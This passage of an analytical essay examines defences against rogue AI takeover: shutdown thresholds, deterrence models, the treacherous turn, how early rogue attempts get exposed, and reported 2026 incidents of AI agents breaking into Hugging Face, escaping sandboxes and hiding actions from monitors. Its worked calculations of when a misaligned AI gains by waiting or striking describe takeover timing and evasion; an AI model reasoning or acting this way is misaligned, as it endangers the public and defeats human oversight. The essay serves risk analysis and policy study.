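Suppose leaders rate the harm of a takeover at 100 and the harm of a national shutdown at 20, and are sure that a shutdown would prevent the takeover. To minimise expected harm, they should order the shutdown once they think a takeover is more than 20% likely. If good reserves reduce the harm of a shutdown to 5, the threshold falls to 5%. If new evidence doubles their estimate every 10 days, they would reach this lower threshold 20 days sooner. An AI whose copies also double every 10 days would then have a quarter as many copies as it would at the 20% threshold.

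Real leaders would probably be less sure what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president about a cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later, and nobody knew the agents' goals. In the example, the number of copies would grow by about 60% in that week.

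Acting on weaker evidence also means more false alarms. If leaders order a shutdown as soon as they think a takeover is 5% likely, and their estimate is right, the shutdown will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. People who have been through one false alarm may refuse to cooperate the next time. An AI could exploit this by causing false alarms before its real attempt. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic shutdowns, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse, for smaller, accidental failures. But he thinks they are generally unsuitable for power grids because a mistake would be so harmful.

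Reserves also determine how long a shutdown can last. If engineers need 90 days to check every machine but a country has food for only 30, leaders may have to reconnect the network with two thirds of the machines unchecked. People could be nearly certain of removing the AI if they left the networks off and replaced the equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to existential.

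Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher, no government has acted on their findings. He considers food the easiest place to start. Although these preparations don't make systems harder to attack, they remain useful against more capable AIs as long as people can still reach the switches. This is one reason to build switches that no hacker can bypass.

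### Acting now or waiting

Resilience may also influence an AI that hasn't gone rogue yet but is weighing its best rogue option against its best alternative. Carlsmith says the rogue option's appeal depends on the power the AI would gain, what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. His example is an employee considering stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. The money may tempt her, but she may also dislike stealing, fear getting caught, or like her job too much to risk it.

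Gruetzemacher claims that resilience can deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Closing the easiest routes to a takeover makes the AI's plans less certain, and the AI also has to allow for a shutdown. The deterrent works only if the AI believes that leaders would order one. A country that would starve within weeks of a shutdown can't credibly threaten one, so food reserves also help with deterrence.

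But a greater willingness to shut AIs down could also provoke the takeover attempt that people want to prevent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives one unit of reward per time step while it runs. The AI values a reward one step later 99% as much as the same reward now, and at each step there is some chance that humans shut it down. It can end this risk by seizing control, at a one-off loss of reward, and the model assumes it always succeeds. The table gives the results for three shutdown risks; the first and last rows apply Saklakov's formula to values not used in the paper.

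| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of seizing control, before the cost | The AI seizes control if this costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99 | (Never) |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 49 |
| 5% | 17 | 99 | 82 |

An AI that expects humans to shut it down however well it behaves has little to lose by fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Deterrence therefore requires a shutdown to be likely after an attack and unlikely otherwise. That may be difficult, because leaders who can tolerate a shutdown may also order one on suspicion alone.

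Carlsmith would rather improve what an AI can expect if it doesn't go rogue. For instance, a company could promise a reward or an amnesty to an AI that reports its own misalignment or another AI's, provided people can check the report. Carlsmith opposes deterring AIs with threats, partly because AIs may deserve moral consideration and partly because threats between powerful agents could end in terrible destruction. The threats he has in mind are of actions that people would take mainly because the AI would dislike them. Shutting down a rogue AI is meant to protect the public, so Carlsmith's objection doesn't clearly apply to Gruetzemacher's plan.

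In Saklakov's model, the AI either seizes control at once or never does, because nothing changes over time. A real AI might expect its chances to improve. Suppose it cares only about takeover and has a 50% chance of succeeding today. In a year it would have a 60% chance, but there is a 30% risk that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting therefore gives it a 42% chance overall, so it acts today.

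Suppose hardening lowers the AI's chance of success to 25% if it acts today, but only to 55% if it acts next year, because by then it will have learned to get past many of the defences. Waiting gives it about a 39% chance overall, so it waits. Hardening has lowered the risk of takeover from 50% to 39% by making the AI wait, which gives its developer time to replace it. If the developer had no plan to replace it, the AI would have waited even without hardening, and hardening would have lowered the risk only from 60% to 55%.

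### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called one result of such patience the "treacherous turn". A weak but misaligned AI cooperates because it would lose a fight. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at giving its developers what they want, so they trust it more and relax their controls. It turns against them once it is strong enough to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the AI could wait to attack until people would find it hardest to coordinate.

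Hardening could make this problem worse by deterring AIs from early attempts that would have failed in public. Suppose an AI is 90% likely to be gone within a year because its developer plans to replace it. Its chance of a successful takeover is 8% if it acts now and 60% if it survives the year, so waiting gives it only a 6% chance overall. It therefore acts now and probably fails, and people learn that it was misaligned. If hardening cut the 8% to below 6%, the AI would have a better chance by waiting.

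If hardening cuts the AI's chance of taking over now to 2% but doesn't affect its chance later, the AI waits. The risk of takeover by this AI falls from 8% to 6%, but people lose a 92% chance of seeing an attempt fail. In most cases the developer replaces the AI without learning its aims, and may give its successor the same ones. Hardening may therefore leave people less prepared for the next AI. Whether the lower risk from this one is worth that depends on how they would have responded to the failed attempt.

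Several things could still make an early AI act before it is ready. Gruetzemacher points out that a system that knows it will soon be replaced may take large risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that an AI helping to design a more capable successor can't be sure the successor will share its aims, unless it secretly solves the alignment problem for itself. In the post's scenario, the AI decides this is too risky and escapes. An AI might also act early because it fears that a rival AI will take over first.

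Other AIs gain nothing by waiting because they want something soon. Carlsmith argues that an AI must care about the future for long enough to gain power and then use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test they were already taking, so waiting a year to grow stronger would have been pointless.

Even with hardening, impatient and careless AIs will therefore probably still make some early attempts, and people can learn from those. But the AIs that hold back will tend to be those that plan furthest ahead, so a record of clumsy failures could make misaligned AIs in general look less dangerous than they are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it had gained control.

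Deterrence also stops working once takeover becomes easy. Carlsmith explains that an AI with many easy routes to power doesn't have to worry much about failure, and can choose one that involves nothing it dislikes. Takeover is then worth attempting if the AI simply prefers ruling the world to its best alternative. He thinks a single AI might gain such an advantage if progress were very fast, but considers this far from certain, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have helped to strengthen the world's defences.

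### When delay is decisive

Delay prevents a takeover only if something improves in the meantime. Suppose people have a fixed chance each month of removing the danger for good, for example by learning to align AI or by agreeing not to build the dangerous kind. Suppose also that a takeover would come after 6 months without hardening and after 24 months with it. The table gives the chance that people remove the danger before the takeover in each case.

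| Monthly chance of removing the danger | Within 6 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 71% |
| 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

An extra 18 months helps only to the extent that people make progress during it, and it can do harm if it slows them down. If a quiet period made people complacent and lowered their monthly chance of removing the danger from 5% to 1%, they would have a 21% chance of removing it within 24 months, compared with 26% within the original 6. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of such complacency among governments, companies and the public if AI merely appears to be aligned.

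Carlsmith's plan to get alignment research out of weaker AIs depends on using the time well. He thinks people should rely only temporarily on restricting those AIs. Well before anyone builds a superintelligence, people would need to turn their early success into a mature science of what motivates AIs, so that they could trust more capable ones. Restraint in building more capable AIs would help by keeping the next generation from arriving before that science was ready.

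Stopping an early rogue AI may gain little time if other developers continue their work. If another company will release an equally dangerous system in six months, removing every copy of the first gains only those six months. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, without trying to slow AI progress. This strategy could prevent a particular catastrophe, but defenders would have to succeed again against each new system. The delay would be decisive only if alignment improved faster than the systems became dangerous.

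Slowing the spread of copies doesn't help if the dangerous AI is a trusted system inside a company, because the company makes the copies itself and has no reason to remove them. Withdrawing the model later may not remove the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that by the time anyone discovers the model's scheming, it could have copied itself many times and broken into other systems. The company might also use this AI for the alignment research that was supposed to make the delay worthwhile. If the AI sabotages that research, the monthly chance of removing the danger could stay close to zero however long the defences outside the company hold.

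## What exposing an early rogue AI achieves

Delaying a rogue AI gains time, and exposing it may give people a reason to use that time well. If hardening makes an early rogue AI fail in public, people may restrain the development of stronger AIs that hardening couldn't have stopped. Hardening would then be decisive despite having defeated only weak systems, so even someone who thinks it will fail against strongly superhuman AI can value it.

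An early rogue AI's misbehavior can help protect against later, stronger systems only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI and convinces people who have the power to act. Those people then have to act, and their response has to restrain the later systems as well as the one that misbehaved.

### The exposure chain

| Link | What strengthens it | How much hardening helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the attempt | Monitoring, alerts, staff on call at weekends | A lot |
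| Investigators trace it to an AI | Detailed logs, records that companies share | A lot |
| People with power believe the evidence | Independent investigators, duties to disclose incidents | Somewhat |
| They act on it | Legal powers, plans made in advance | Little |
| Their action restrains later systems | Laws and agreements that cover every developer | Hardly at all |

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 50% chance of noticing an attempt and, if they notice it, a 60% chance of tracing it to an AI. Officials then have a 60% chance of believing the evidence, a 50% chance of acting on it if they do, and a 10% chance that their action leads to lasting restraint. Overall, the attempt has about a 0.9% chance of leading to lasting restraint. If better monitoring and logs raised the chances of noticing and tracing to 90% each, the overall chance would rise to 2.4%. Perfect monitoring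 and logs would raise it only to 3%. Raising the chance that official action leads to lasting restraint from 10% to 50% would help more, bringing the overall chance to 4.5% without any improvement in monitoring or logs.

Repeated attempts favour the defenders in this chain, because the defenders may need to succeed only once. With twenty such attempts, the chance that at least one leads to lasting restraint is about 17% without the better monitoring and 39% with it. This assumes that governments judge each attempt afresh. A government that has ignored ten incidents will probably ignore the eleventh too, unless the evidence builds up.

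A barrier helps expose a rogue AI only if it leaves a record that somebody reads. Disclosure duties matter too, because developers know about many incidents that the public doesn't. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By contrast, ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded only 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. The two figures measure different things, and one incident may have affected several organisations. But the review suggests that exposing one attack can lead investigators to others, because it gives them a reason to search and some idea of what to look for.

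### Whether people would act on the evidence

In a 2024 post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that catching AIs trying to escape would convince their developers to slow down. A developer has several reasons to carry on. The AI's behaviour may have a harmless explanation. Engineers can usually fix the flaw the AI exploited and train it not to do the same thing again, which makes the problem look solved even if its aims haven't changed. And a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and investors without making the world much safer.

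In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky draws a comparison with how governments responded to Covid-19. They did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though some people suspect the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory.

The comparison is a weaker test of whether governments act on good evidence than it seems, because nobody has established where the virus came from. Supporters of the research could therefore deny that it had done any harm. An AI attack that leaves server logs should be easier to trace.

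American policy on gain-of-function research has also changed more than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of these studies for three years. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. The 2014 pause followed accidents that caused no known illness, while the 2025 order came five years after a pandemic began, so the size of a disaster is a poor guide to how quickly governments respond. But neither measure was a permanent ban or stopped other governments from funding the work.

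In an essay on restraint, Carlsmith makes the best case that evidence could change policy. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He thinks political will might change dramatically as direct evidence of the dangers accumulates, AI's power becomes harder to deny, and AI affects more people's lives. He warns against judging what is possible from the present political climate. To show how much effort people can make when they feel threatened, he uses Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

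This claim is weaker than saying that catching one AI would lead to restraint. Carlsmith thinks serious international restraint is difficult even with strong political will. But his argument allows that an incident could seem to change nothing at the time and still make people more prepared to respond to the next one.

### The companies' pauses

The responses to the break-ins of 2026 are a first test of the chain, and the early steps went fairly well. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, knew that AI agents were responsible, and helped OpenAI discover that the agents were its own. Few people disputed the facts, because both companies published accounts and outside researchers checked some of them. People disagreed more about what the attack meant, since the agents had been trying to pass a test.

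That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a slowdown. The reason they gave was that companies might be close to automating AI research. They didn't mention the break-ins.

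OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported its own measures, including halting external tests of its models' hacking ability and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks.

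On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) write that this agreement came after the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned of a threat to humanity. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump as obstacles.

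OpenAI's next pause began eight days later, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no route out that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

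The September pause suggests that the earlier exposure had changed how OpenAI reacted. In June and July it had let tests continue or resume soon after warning signs, but in September it stopped training because a model had limited internet access. However, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research also reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

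Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision did not stop OpenAI from developing successors, and AISI later published tests of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic then announced a longer delay on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. The company had postponed pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.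 Smaller research projects continued, which will partly make up for the delay. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

### The governments' responses

On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving its models. ITWeb reports that he and more than 20 other state attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate large AI models after reports of cyber incidents at leading companies.

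The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. At the time, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

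The accord was still voluntary when officials met the companies on 3 December, but it now had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same day, each will announce a process for checking, among other things, that its models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The concern about unexpected access closely matches what happened in the break-ins. If the auditors are competent and free to publish, the accord could make later incidents easier to notice, trace and believe, but these commitments don't limit how capable the next models may be.

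Trump has opposed such limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said people had to be very careful in managing its bad elements.

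The United States and China have nevertheless started to discuss AI risks. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

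When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The one specific commitment Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This might prevent a rogue AI from controlling some weapons, but it doesn't slow the development of more capable AI. The incident channel would be more useful for exposing a rogue AI, because if one escaped in one country and spread to the other, a quick warning could help both countries find its copies.

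### What lasted and what the break-ins caused

| Response | How long | Binding in law | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's August measures | Several weeks | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | No | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One model's release | No | OpenAI |
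| California's inquiry | Open-ended | Yes, but only to provide information | OpenAI |
| FTC inquiry | Open-ended | No limits on development so far | Several AI companies |
| White House accord | Continuing, with deadlines up to January 2027 | No | Six companies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Continuing | No | Two governments |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No | Anthropic |

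The measures that slowed development were short and each applied to one company, while the broader measures did not slow it. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

The break-ins also caused only part of this response. They clearly led to OpenAI's August pause, California's subpoena and the state attorneys general's appeal to Congress. OpenAI's September pause followed another escape. But the employees based the argument in their letter on the automation of research, the FTC inquiry was already under way, and Amodei denied that an incident had caused his company's longest delay. The companies' agreement in September came less than eight weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but it also followed the researcher's resignation.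 Nobody can tell whether the resignation would have had the same effect in a year without break-ins.

The evidence on Shlegeris's doubt is mixed. The developers did slow down after catching their AIs, but they soon resumed training. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Events so far support Yudkowsky's doubt about governments more strongly. But five months is a short time to pass a law, and governments' failure to act by December doesn't show that the evidence had no effect.

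### Small incidents and political pressure

Good hardening keeps incidents small, and small incidents may persuade fewer people that AI needs to be restrained. The attack on Hugging Face ended with stolen code and replaced passwords. If the same agents had shut down hospitals for a week, Congress might have passed a law by December. Someone who thinks only a disaster will make people restrain AI might therefore conclude that hardening is harmful.

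A simple model shows when that could be true. Suppose rogue AIs make one attempt after another until one takes over or people adopt lasting restraint. Each attempt ends in a takeover, serious damage or minor damage. Serious damage has a 30% chance of leading to restraint, and minor damage has a 5% chance.

| | Takeover | Serious damage | Minor damage | Chance that an attempt leads to restraint | Chance that takeover comes before restraint |
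|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 10% | 60% | 30% | 19.5% | 34% |
| Hardening that prevents most takeovers | 2% | 18% | 80% | 9.4% | 18% |
| Hardening that mainly prevents damage | 6% | 18% | 76% | 9.2% | 39% |

In both rows with hardening, each attempt is about half as likely to lead to restraint. Hardening still improves the outcome if it cuts the chance of takeover by more than that, as in the middle row, but worsens it if it mostly prevents the lesser damage that would have alarmed people. Defences that block the steps a takeover needs, such as seizing large amounts of computing power, are therefore less likely to make the outcome worse than defences that only clean up after small attacks.

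The model leaves out the harm that the serious incidents do to people, which is a strong reason not to allow any. A disaster could also weaken the institutions that have to respond, or lead them to adopt a hasty law that protects nobody.

Whether people stop an AI early or late may matter less than it seems. If a company catches its AI trying to start an unmonitored copy of itself or weaken the tests on its successor, letting the AI succeed before revealing this would probably not make the evidence much more convincing. An escape is different, because copies spreading across the world would alarm far more people than a blocked attempt. It is also the kind of incident people are least sure they could reverse.

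The public has occasionally learned something from poor safeguards. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for another, and some people joked or argued that it should be free. Better safeguards would have kept the public from seeing this early example of an AI behaving strangely, but the episode didn't lead to lasting restraint.

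People can also respond strongly to events that harm nobody. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough for an emergency review group to form. Although this was a research result and not an AI escaping control, it suggests that evidence can be persuasive without damage when experts can check it themselves and know who is responsible for responding.

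Aviation deals with this problem by learning from near misses as well as crashes. Pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous mistakes even when everyone lands safely, and regulators can change the rules before anyone dies. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

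Something similar for AI would make incidents public even when defenders had kept them small. Companies would have to report blocked attempts and keep the records, and independent investigators would publish what the AI was trying to do and how far it could have got. Amodei's second essay proposes part of this, a legal duty to report serious incidents publicly. Much would depend on what counts as serious, because a rule that covered only incidents with large losses would miss the attempts that failed because of good hardening.

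### What lasting restraint would need

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by many. A company can "burn" its lead by spending that time on safety, but it gains only as much time as it was ahead. A company that drops out of the race leaves the remaining danger up to its rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay, for instance, could delay the frontier only if no rival used those six weeks to overtake it.

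Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, since governments already prevent private companies from taking much smaller risks with nuclear power and aircraft. He thinks it reasonable to bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified its safety case. He also doubts that a single pause would be enough if the race then resumed unchanged. He thinks the restrictions should apply again at each new level of capability, but should include a way to approve systems that meet the standard and allow safety research to continue.

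The companies' November proposals have some of these features. Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The wait would lengthen a six-month model generation to eight or nine months. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

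David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law that made every company copy them would not be enough.

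The hardest part is international. Carlsmith disputes the common belief that two countries developing AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 60, one that neither dominates at 80, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives the country's expected value.

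| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 72 | 24 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 37 |

The country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Restraint can last in such a game only if each side trusts the other to keep to it or can verify that it does. Carlsmith sees some hope for verification because advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make. The United States already uses its leverage over the chip supply, but for competition. BigGo Finance reports that the US tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit.

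Restraint also has drawbacks that could outweigh its benefits. Carlsmith is most concerned that international limits could concentrate power or benefit authoritarian governments. Delay postpones the good that safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. He estimates that each year of an ideal slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

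The situation is a stag hunt only for leaders who believe the danger is large. A leader who put the risk of extinction at 5% from rushing and 1% if both countries held back would value rushing alone at 95 and mutual restraint at 79, and so would rush even if the rival had stopped. If mutual restraint always cuts the risk to a fifth, as in Carlsmith's example, it becomes better than rushing alone once the leader puts the risk from rushing above about 24%. Exposing an early rogue AI can raise that estimate, but exposing agents that broke into a company to pass a test may not raise it enough for a president who considers AI almost completely good.
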